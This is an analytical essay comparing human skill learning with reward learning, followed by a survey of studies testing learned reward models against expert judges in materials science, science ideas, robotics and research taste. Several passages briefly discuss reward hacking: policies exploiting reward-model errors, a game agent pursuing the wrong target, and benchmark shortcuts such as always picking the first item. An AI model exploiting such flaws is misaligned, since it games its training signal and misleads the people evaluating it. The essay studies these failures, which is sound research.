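A tennis player has goals in the ordinary sense, such as keeping the ball in court and winning the match, but can't describe the movement that would achieve them.

Hubert's brother Stuart Dreyfus, who worked with him on skill, allows for such goals. In *System 0* (2014), he says that people always use a skill under a *perspective*, which determines what they pay attention to. A baseball outfielder running to catch an easy ball attends to the angle at which he sees it. If it becomes clear that he can't reach the ball, he attends instead to the wall's position, the score and the runners on base.

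Other writers worry that Hubert Dreyfus's account leaves too little room for thought. White concludes that it can still include deliberate practice, in which experts set out to learn something new or extend what they can do. *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* gives thought a larger role. It divides learning to move into *reasoning* about which actions lead to which outcomes, *refinement* of the details, and *retrieval* of the right skill for the situation. Hubert Dreyfus's account fits refinement best.

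He also thinks that people become experts only if they take responsibility for their choices and replay them afterwards, move by move, although he says the point is to let mistakes sink in rather than to analyse them. A player can therefore aim to win, work deliberately on a weak backhand and still not know what the best backhand would be. This claim is more modest than Hubert Dreyfus's but easier to defend, and it is enough for a comparison with reward learning.

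### A tailor and a wide lapel

A tailor looks at a jacket, feels that the lapels are too wide and cuts them narrower. Rietveld (2008), in *Situated normativity*, uses this example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to explain how skilled people tell better from worse without deliberating. The tailor's feeling is *directed discontent*, a dissatisfaction that already includes what to change.

"Too wide" is more informative than "cold", because the tailor then knows to make the lapels narrower. It still doesn't specify success, since the tailor may not know the right width until the lapels look right. Similarly, the gallery visitor who finds the view too close knows to step back, but may not know how far until the view looks right.

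The standard behind the tailor's feeling is also a shared one. Rietveld argues that people get such things right because they reliably take part in a shared custom. In a lift, for example, people immediately stand a suitable distance apart without thinking about it. That distance depends on local habits and on how full the lift is.

### Dreyfus's comparison with reinforcement learning

Hubert Dreyfus saw that calls of "hot" and "cold" alone couldn't explain skill. Someone guided only by those calls could succeed only by trial and error, but an expert tennis player senses which movement would make things better.

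Hubert Dreyfus explains this with a theory from the neuroscientist Walter Freeman. Past successes and failures shape the connections in the brain, so that its activity tends to settle into stable patterns, like a ball rolling into a valley. The slope under the ball is enough to guide it, without a map of the valley. Dreyfus suggests that a tennis player feels something like this slope as tension. But Freeman developed the theory to explain perception, and applying it to tennis is speculative.

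Dreyfus briefly compares human skill learning with reinforcement learning. He writes that a simulated learner, much like a novice, starts with a goal and reports of success and failure. It gradually develops the equivalent of a sense of how it is doing at each moment, without needing to represent the goal. In support, he cites a 1998 paper, co-written by his brother, about an *actor-critic* system, which pairs a policy (the actor) with a critic.

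In *Intelligence without representation*, Dreyfus instead contrasts reinforcement learning, where the researcher defines success, with human learning, where success depends on what the person finds satisfying. These remarks are compatible, because a researcher can define success without putting the definition into the learner.

The critic in reward learning is the natural candidate for a skilled person's sense of how things are going. Stuart Dreyfus describes a simulated outfielder that gets a reward of 1 if it is close to the ball when the ball comes down, and 0 otherwise. If the critic's estimate of future reward rises after the outfielder changes speed or direction, the rise reinforces that change, as a call of "warmer" would. Neither the critic nor the network that chooses the movements has to calculate where the ball will land.

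Stuart Dreyfus believes that the brain learns skills in much this way, with the chemical dopamine as the reward signal. Some of his evidence comes from people with amnesia, who learned to read mirror-reversed text even though they couldn't remember practising, and people with Parkinson's disease, who lost skills but kept their memory for facts. This is good evidence that skills and factual memories depend on different brain systems, but weaker evidence that the skill system contains an actor and a critic. Neuroscientists also still disagree about whether dopamine carries the error signal or controls how fast learning happens.

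A critic in the brain, if it has one, would explain how a learner can use a standard from moment to moment, but not where the standard comes from. In the baseball simulation, a programmer wrote a line that defines how close to the ball is close enough.

### Two thousand throws at a skittle

In *Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning as a General Theory of Practice-Based Motor Skill Learning*, Haith (2026) tested whether the policy gradient, without a critic, could reproduce how people improve at physical tasks. He compared simulations with data from three earlier experiments.

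| Task | Approximate amount of practice | What the simulated learner's reward measured |
|---|---|---|
| Throw a virtual ball around a post to hit a skittle | 2,000 throws | How close the ball came to the skittle |
| Steer a cursor with both hands, using unfamiliar controls | 2,500 attempts | How close the cursor ended to the target |
| Guide a cursor through a narrow arc by moving the wrist | 1,000 attempts | Staying near the middle, moving smoothly and stopping at the end |

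In the skittles task, a throw consists of an angle and a speed. The simulated learner has a usual throw and a spread around it, so its throws follow a bell curve. After each throw, it updates its usual angle by

learning rate × (reward − recent average reward) × (angle thrown − usual angle) / spread²

Suppose the usual angle is 30 degrees, the spread is 2 degrees, and one throw is at 33 degrees. Recent throws have missed by 20 centimetres on average, but this one misses by 12. If the reward is minus the miss in centimetres, this throw's reward is 8 above average. With a learning rate of 0.05, the usual angle rises by 0.05 × 8 × 3/4 = 0.3 degrees. If the throw had missed by 28 centimetres, the usual angle would have fallen by 0.3 degrees instead. A good throw also narrows the spread if it was close to the usual angle, or widens it if it was far away.

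People learning the skittles task first shifted their typical throw and then slowly became more consistent. The simulated learner did the same, though a little slower to make the first shift. In the cursor task, a simulated learner that started with random behaviour needed about 1,000 attempts to become as good as people were at the start, probably because people had worked out something about the controls by thinking. When Haith started the simulation from each person's early behaviour, its progress closely matched theirs. In the arc task, people and the simulation also improved at a similar pace.

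These matches are less impressive than they look, because Haith chose the learning rates to fit the speed of human learning. One of the journal's reviewers said the result isn't surprising, since a bell curve with an adjustable centre and spread can easily reproduce people's gains in accuracy and consistency. Another noted that Haith didn't test whether learning carried over to new situations, which is a major feature of human skill. The editors called the evidence in Haith's preprint convincing, but said it is unclear when the theory gives insights that other theories don't.

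The reviewers' most relevant objection is that people in all three tasks could see where they had missed. Someone who sees the ball pass to the left of the skittle can aim further right next time without needing a grade.

Mirror reversal can distinguish these two ways of learning. Suppose a screen reverses your movements, so moving your hand left sends the cursor right. If the cursor lands too far to the right, the habitual correction is to move your hand further left, which makes the error worse. A learner that receives only a grade has no such habit. *What Deep Reinforcement Learning Tells Us About Human Motor Learning And Vice-versa* tested three major families of reinforcement learning algorithms on a mirror-reversal task, and none behaved like people. So when people can see their errors, they seem to use the direction as well as the size. The policy gradient may still describe the slow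 refinement that follows.

### Grades and directions

A reward model might give the tailor's jacket a 2.1, but that score doesn't show whether to cut the lapels or let them out. This seems to be a basic difference between a reward and directed discontent, which does indicate which way to change the jacket.

The best reply is that training gets its direction from more than the reward number. In the skittles example, the reward was only a number, but the throw was 3 degrees above the usual angle, and the two together showed which way to move. A policy gradient gets a direction in the same way, by combining sampled summaries with their rewards. A critic that rates several possible next steps can also show which is most promising before the learner takes one. People or other models can also write a critique, such as "cut the second sentence", which the policy can use to revise its answer.

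This reply is right about the trained system as a whole, but the signal still differs from the tailor's feeling. Finding a direction by sampling can take many attempts. If a tailor changed ten measurements at random, one grade for the whole jacket wouldn't show which changes had helped, and it would take many more jackets to find out. A tailor who sees that the lapels are too wide knows what to change after one jacket. A written critique also gives a direction immediately, but only because it adds instruction to the grade.

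### Standards that get finer

According to Hubert Dreyfus, practice also changes what people count as good. Experts learn to distinguish situations that once looked the same and to respond to each differently. Haith similarly argues that a golf shot that would delight a beginner could disappoint an accomplished player, so the reward that guides practice ought to change as the player improves.

A reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains. As the policy improves, it needs higher scores to beat its own average, but the scores are still computed the same way. Suppose two summaries read equally well, but one suggests a cause that isn't in the original post. An editor may learn to notice this, but if the reward model gives both summaries 2.1, further training on its scores can't teach the policy to prefer the accurate one.

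Developers can collect new comparisons and update the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did throughout their backflip experiment. The people making the comparisons then refine the system's standard. Haith suggests that in people, too, deliberate thought may act as a critic that adjusts the reward during practice. If so, a golfer can update the standard alone, whereas a policy normally depends on somebody else to do it.

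One advantage of a fixed standard is that developers can compare results from different stages of training. People who revise their own standards can make them worse.

### A flattering mirror

Hubert Dreyfus thinks that people can't become experts without emotional involvement, and that learners who stay detached tend to stagnate. Competent drivers feel shaken after a skid, and chess players feel a mistake in the pit of the stomach. These feelings strengthen responses that worked and weaken those that didn't. He says neural networks are alien to us partly because they have no emotional response to success and failure.

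But a numerical reward can strengthen and weaken responses without any feeling. In Stuart Dreyfus's own account, emotion is the source of the brain's reward signals, which makes it similar in function to the reward in a training loop. If emotion contributes to learning only by strengthening successful responses, a network's lack of feeling doesn't matter much.

Caring about the result also gives people a reason to question their own signals. If a tailor's mirror makes every suit look good, a tailor who cares whether the suit fits has a reason to check it some other way. Policy-gradient training, by contrast, reinforces an answer that exploits a mistake in the reward model as much as a good answer with the same score.

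People can have this problem too. Stuart Dreyfus warns that a skill system that learns by following its dopamine signals can produce addiction if something hijacks those signals. People who care about the result have a reason to check it, but they may not do so.

### What counts as similar

Learning from experience requires treating new situations as similar to old ones. Hubert Dreyfus points out that any two things are similar in countless ways, so a network might use similarities no person would consider. He thinks people generalise alike because they have similar brains and bodies. For example, things within reach come up early and often in everyone's life, and people find the same kinds of outcome satisfying.

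He concluded that networks without bodies would look "hopelessly stupid" to us. That prediction was too strong, because language models have no bodies and yet write summaries that people prefer to human-written ones. A likely reason is that they learn from text by people who had bodies and shared customs, and the similarities that matter to those people affect what they write.

The narrower point about similarity is better supported. Deliberately rewording an answer while keeping its meaning can reverse a reward model's ranking, so reward models are sensitive to differences that most readers would ignore.

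The game-playing agent that ran to the right instead of going to the coin is another example. Dreyfus observed that when a network generalises in an unexpected way, we can call it a failure or say that it was generalising by a different standard of similarity all along.

Rietveld's point about shared customs raises a separate problem with the people who provide the comparisons. A tailor spends years in the trade learning what looks right, whereas the contractors who judged clips for Christiano and colleagues had only a brief description of the task and a few seconds per pair. Developers can hire people with more experience, but if they pool choices from people trained in different traditions, the reward model may learn a compromise that none of those people would endorse.

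### Can the caller help without knowing where the object is?

Merleau-Ponty admitted that it seems impossible to sense an improvement without sensing what would count as success, and he called the ability to do so magical. The problem looks especially hard in the game of hot and cold, because the caller has to know where the object is.

In an eye test, an optician shows you two lenses and asks which is clearer. You can answer correctly without knowing your prescription, and after enough answers the optician can find it. You see directly which lens is sharper, so you don't have to measure how far each is from the right one. This explains how, in judgements like these, people can sense an improvement without a picture of success. Merleau-Ponty's comparison of the gallery visitor to someone focusing a microscope suggests the same explanation.

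In reward learning, the people who provide feedback sometimes know what success looks like and sometimes don't. A programmer who writes a unit test for a sorting function knows the right output, and the people who judged the backflips knew what a backflip was. Someone who compares two poems is more like the patient in the eye test, and may prefer one without knowing what the best poem on the subject would be. A reward model trained on such choices doesn't need a description of the best poem either.

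Comparisons may capture knowledge that experts can't put into words. Stuart Dreyfus (2010), in *Neuroscience and operations research*, argues that experts who try to explain a skilled decision often make up a sophisticated version of the rules they learned as beginners. If so, a rubric based on their explanations could leave out what they actually respond to, which gives developers a reason to ask experts to choose between answers as well as list criteria. Such rubrics can still help, and the ones that physicians wrote for HealthBench improved training.

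A caller who judges only what is in front of them can also lead a learner to the wrong place. Stuart Dreyfus notes that learning by successive improvement often ends at a point where no small change helps, even if something quite different would be better. A writer who accepts only edits that improve the current draft may keep polishing a dull essay instead of starting a better one.

The eye test also works because the patient can see which lens is better. Writing can have faults that readers can't detect from the text alone. A summary with an invented fact may read better than an accurate one, and people who don't check it against the original may well prefer it.

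## How well do learned signals agree with expert judges?

A common test of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy against human labels. If the label is one expert's choice, the result depends on that expert as well as the model, because a second expert would sometimes choose the other item.

### How often do experts agree with each other?

Suppose experts share a standard of quality, and each expert's choices match it in 80% of pairs. Two experts agree when both match the standard (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or both miss it (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), so they agree on 68% of pairs. A model that followed the standard perfectly would agree with either expert on 80% of pairs, which is more often than the experts agree with each other, because the model adds no mistakes of its own. No model could reliably do better.

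The same calculation gives a rough ceiling for other levels of agreement, all of which come up in the studies below.

| How often two experts agree | Best accuracy to expect against one expert's choices |
|---|---|
| 53% | 62% |
| 61% | 73% |
| 68% | 80% |
| 77% | 87% |

These ceilings assume that every pair is equally hard and that experts make mistakes independently. Labels that combine several opinions have a higher ceiling. If three experts each match the standard 80% of the time, their majority matches it about 90% of the time.

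Experts can also agree with each other and be wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued that expert intuition deserves trust when the field has regular cues to good or bad results and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. They also warned that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign of being right. A tennis player gets feedback within a second or two, when each shot lands, but someone who chooses between research projects may wait years for a result and rarely learns what the rejected projects would have produced.

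### Ten experts and 200 pairs of band diagrams

Electrons in a crystal can have only certain energies, which physicists plot against momentum as curves called *bands*. A band is flat where its energy hardly changes with momentum. If a flat band lies near the *Fermi level*, roughly the highest energy that electrons fill, the interactions between electrons matter more, which can lead to unusual magnetism or superconductivity.

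Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, compared experts' judgement of flat bands with a written score. A crystal's score is the smallest gap between the highest and lowest energy of any single band, counting only bands that stay within 0.2 electronvolts of the Fermi level over at least half of the diagram. A crystal with no qualifying band ranks last.

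Ten researchers trained in materials science or condensed-matter physics each compared the same 200 pairs of diagrams. Their majority choice matched the score in 83% of pairs, excluding ties.

The other 17% could come from random mistakes or from a different standard. Checking whether the experts disagree with the score on the same pairs is one way to tell. Suppose two experts each disagree with it on 20% of pairs. They will disagree with each other on 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs if their departures from the score are independent, and on none if those departures always fall on the same pairs. Among the ten experts, 44 of the 45 possible pairings disagreed less often than independent mistakes would predict.

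Differences in difficulty could produce some of this pattern even if the experts shared no standard. Suppose half the pairs are so easy that no expert departs from the score, and the other half are close calls on which each expert departs 40% of the time at random. Each expert still departs on 20% of all pairs, but two experts disagree on 24%, not 32%. Okabe and colleagues accept that the count of 44 doesn't establish whether the experts share a standard, but they report that the gap still suggests one after they allow for difficulty.

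They also collected 3,504 votes for training and fitted a reward to them with the Bradley-Terry model, adding a chance that any recorded vote was the reverse of what the expert meant. They estimated this chance at about 5%, whereas 21% of the votes disagreed with the written score. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Bradley-Terry model already allows for inconsistent choices between similar items, so the 5% doesn't include all the randomness in the votes.

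The distinction matters because random errors in a reward often do little harm to training, but a policy trained on the written score can't learn a preference that the score consistently ignores.

### A crystal generator guided by experts' choices

Okabe and colleagues then used the fitted reward to guide a *diffusion model*, which produces a crystal by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. At each step the model generated 32 ways to continue, and the procedure favoured those likely to end in a crystal with a high reward, without changing the model itself.

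A rater compared guided and unguided crystals that had started from the same noise, without knowing which was which. The rater preferred the guided crystal in 65% of pairs, leaving out ties, and the guided crystal did better on the written score in 57%. The rater was one of the paper's authors, so we can't tell how often other experts would have agreed.

The researchers also ranked 7,958 guided crystals by the written score and by the learned reward. The two rankings overlapped most for crystals with clearly flat bands. Of the 398 crystals in the top 5% by written score, 77 were also in the top 5% by learned reward, compared with about 20 expected by chance. But 221 of the 796 crystals in the top tenth by learned reward (28%) had no band that qualified for a written score. The share among all the generated crystals was 43%, so the learned reward favours qualifying crystals but still ranks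 many others highly.

The difference seems to come mostly from the rule that a band must stay near the Fermi level over half of the diagram. The learned reward also favours shorter flat stretches, and it ranks two known compounds highly, KCo₂As₂ and CoGa, that a search using the score would discard. Other physicists had already linked a flat band in KCo₂As₂ to its unusual magnetic behaviour, so in that case the experts' standard identified a physically meaningful feature. The new crystals that the generator proposed exist only in calculations so far, and laboratory tests would be a much better check on the experts' judgement.

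### Scientists rating ideas from their own field

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had language models propose hypotheses based on the questions behind recent papers, then asked the scientists who wrote those papers to rate the hypotheses. In total, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. The researchers paired ideas that the same scientist had rated and trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model on the pairs.

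| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained for biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Reward model trained for social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best of three leading public reward models | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, a language model with web search | 43% | 41% | 55% |

The public reward models had done well on RewardBench, a general test of agreement with human preferences, but were close to chance here. Training on scientists' ratings closed part of the gap. Language models asked to rate the ideas directly gave most of them similar marks, a little above the middle of the scale, so the ratings were of little use for telling the ideas apart.

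For comparison, Bao and colleagues calculated how often conference reviewers agree, using 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one set of reviewers scored one submission higher than another, a second set ranked the two in the same order 61% of the time.

The reward model's 62–69% result does not mean that it predicts scientists better than other scientists do. The conference figure compares scores from different people, so one strict reviewer can reverse the order of two submissions. In the reward model's test, the same scientist gave both ratings in a pair, which removes that problem. The conference reviewers also judged submissions, while the scientists judged short hypotheses. For a fair comparison, a second scientist would need to rate the same pairs of ideas.

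The ratings may not reliably predict which ideas would work. Scientists rated ideas that resembled their own as more feasible and more likely to be true, though less novel. They may be right, since they know those areas best, or they may just prefer their own approach. A reward model trained on the ratings could learn the same tendency in either case.

### Robots that seem to be making progress

A robot's success is often easier to see than a research idea's, and reward models for robots do fairly well on simple tasks. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three reward models that score videos of robots. The videos came from a project in which a person gives a robot an instruction, watches several policies attempt it, and scores each attempt from 0 to 100. They added up each model's scores over a video and checked whether the totals ranked the attempts in the same order as the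 person did.

The three models ranked 72–77% of pairs correctly on tasks such as picking up an object and putting it somewhere else. Accuracy fell to the low or middle 60s on pouring and on turning objects to a new position, and to 52–62% on tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing would get 50%.

The models also missed failures that a person would notice at once. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave the attempt high rewards. In another, a robot pouring nuts from a cup spilled some outside the plate, but two of the models kept raising their scores as the nuts fell.

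One of those two models, ReWind, was trained on videos of successful demonstrations. Its target for each frame was the share of the video that had passed, so frame 40 of 100 had a target of 0.4. The developers also altered some videos to look like failures and set their targets to 0. A model trained this way mostly learns how far along an attempt looks. A robot that spills nuts while moving the cup along the usual path still looks like it is making progress, and an altered video of a success is a poor substitute for a video of a real spill.

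A common test of these models can't detect the problem because it checks whether a model's scores rise in the same order as the frames of an expert's video. A model could pass perfectly just by counting frames. Tian and colleagues argue that developers should collect and share more recordings of robots failing. When they added real failure videos to the prompt of one reward model, it agreed with people more often and made fewer serious mistakes.

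Some of the disagreement may come from the human evaluators. A single evaluator scored each set of attempts, and another might weigh a small spill differently against a slow but tidy attempt.

### Choosing between safety research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked whether language models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. A language model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each one. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

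In a study by Baig and colleagues, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time before discussion. Discussion alone did not help, as agreement afterwards was 49% across all confidence levels. Agreement was 68% for scores that researchers gave after discussion with strong confidence.

Recordings of the discussions help explain why. In about a third of disagreements, one person had misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier work, or both found the text confusing. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. Talking can correct a misreading in minutes, but only experiments could settle many arguments about whether a technique would work.

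The final benchmark contains 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these choices. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Because the pairs were picked for being clear-cut, both figures overstate how well researchers agree about proposals in general.

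The best of 19 language models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's choice in 60% of pairs. With only 92 pairs, a judge that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best of 19 could have reached 60% partly by luck. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more room to reason, and by a similar amount when it scored the proposals one at a time, which suggests some real ability.

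Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both came out after Fable 5 and were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. But the benchmark is too small to rank the models reliably.

Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure is comparable with its overall 60%, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The models were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but judging from their explanations, they often seem to have done so anyway. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 points. The low accuracy on these pairs looks more like a consistent difference in standards from the experts than an inability to judge, although 18 pairs are too few to be sure.

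The researchers also judged quickly, with 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or 6 minutes each, plus about 4 minutes each for discussion. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. When a model disagrees with a ten-minute judgement, the model could occasionally be right.

### Scoring 96% by always choosing the first item

A high score can be as misleading as a low one. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of TasteBench, which covers visual design, branding, books and technical work. Three experts judged 250 pairs, and the benchmark tests whether models pick the same item as the majority.

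In the pilot, the better item nearly always came first, so a program that always chose the first item would score 0.956. A program that only searched the file names for a telltale word scored 0.912. A model could therefore score well by using either shortcut, without judging the items' quality.

Shuffling the order and renaming the files easily fixes both faults. It is harder to fix a third, which is that some pairs are too easy to show whether a judge is fine or merely adequate. Even with the order shuffled, all five models that Wu and colleagues tested got every branding, book and technical pair right. The experts had also agreed on all of those pairs, probably because one item was plainly worse, so the ceiling was 100%. The models' scores differed only on the visual pairs, where they ranged from about 84% to 91%.

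The order in which proposals are presented can affect a model's judgments even in a well-balanced test. On TASTE, swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so Baig and colleagues averaged the results over both orders.

A benchmark can also use a model as the judge without showing that its scores agree with those of experts. *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a single model to score AI-generated designs and award-winning ones made for the same purpose. One image generator, ArtArk, got a higher average score than the award winners. Its designs may be better, or the model's scores may depend on different qualities from the ones that win design awards. An account called ArtArk-AI hosts the benchmark's code, which is another reason to want an independent panel.

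### Letting later results decide

Another way to avoid depending on experts' opinions is to wait and see which choice worked. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, did this with records of AI systems working on long programming and machine-learning tasks. Their dataset is called Taste-Bench, but has nothing to do with TasteBench. (A third project, *TasteBench*, is about predicting how foods taste.)

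Some questions in Taste-Bench come from two attempts at the same task that began the same way and then took different directions. If only one attempt passed the tests, its direction is the right answer. Other questions come from a single attempt in which the system tried one direction, failed, and then finished the task another way. The model being tested sees the two directions and the work that came before them, but not what happened next.

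| Benchmark | What the judge compares | What decides the right answer | Score from guessing | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE | Two safety research proposals | One confident researcher's scores | 50% | 60% |
| TasteBench | Two designs, books or technical works | The majority of three experts | 50% if shuffled | 91% on visual pairs, 100% on the rest |
| Taste-Bench | Two directions for a task | How the attempts turned out | 25% | 59.7% |

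The two scores of about 60% aren't comparable. Taste-Bench asks every question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and counts an answer as correct only if the model is right both times. Guessing therefore scores 25%, and always picking the first option scores 0.

The 14 models scored 62.3% on average when the earlier work contained a fact that ruled out one direction, but only 21.0%, no better than guessing, when the better direction became clear only after further work. Pan and colleagues tested whether more reasoning helped two models, and it didn't. Some of the results may have been impossible to predict from what the models could see.

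A later result is also an imperfect label, because a good direction can fail when the system carries it out badly, and a poor one can succeed by luck. Pan and colleagues tried to remove such cases by keeping a question only if several model judges, after reading the full record, all agreed with its answer. This and other checks left 502 of the 4,657 candidate questions. Two people then reviewed 100 of those. After seeing how the attempts turned out, they agreed with the answer in 170 of the 172 judgements where they had a clear preference.

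Later results can also be used for training. The researchers gave a teacher model the right directions, had it explain them, and trained a second model on its reasoning. The second model then chose better directions on unfamiliar tasks and completed more programming tasks from a separate benchmark. No expert had to say which direction was better, but somebody had to write the tests used to grade the attempts.

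### What makes agreement easier

Comparing percentages across these studies is risky because each used its own pairs, and some used easy ones. Comparisons within a study are more reliable because the judges stay the same while the material changes.

The robot study suggests that agreement depends on whether the outcome is visible and how much the details matter. Anyone can see whether a cup has reached the shelf, but judging a wiped whiteboard requires noticing how the robot held the eraser and what it missed. Inc. Russia reports a similar pattern in a Carnegie Mellon University experiment in which GPT-6 Astra judged papers that AI systems had written about open scientific problems. Scientists agreed with its verdicts on research direction in every case, but with its verdicts on scientific quality in only about two-thirds of cases.

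A learned signal can do well without expert opinion if the outcome is on record. Okabe and colleagues trained another reward on a database of crystals, each labeled by whether anyone had reported making it. They tested it on pairs with one crystal that someone had made and one known only from calculations. It picked the crystal that someone had made in 87% of cases, compared with 74% for a standard rule based on stability. Researchers may never have tried to make some of the crystals known only from calculations, so the record isn't a perfect measure of what is possible.

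Taste-Bench shows that delay makes judging harder, and polished presentation can hide the problem. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI-written research proposals with papers that scientists published the following year. Expert reviewers who didn't know which were which found that the two groups differed least in presentation and most in expected success. A reward model that learned mainly from how proposals read would therefore miss the most important difference.

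Shared training among experts probably helps too, but the evidence is less direct. The ten materials researchers had learned to read the same kind of diagram, and they departed from the written score in similar ways. The ten safety researchers work in a younger field and often disagreed about which techniques would work. But the materials researchers could also see everything they had to judge in a band diagram, while the safety researchers had to predict a proposal's results. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have people with the same training judge proposals before and after the results came in.
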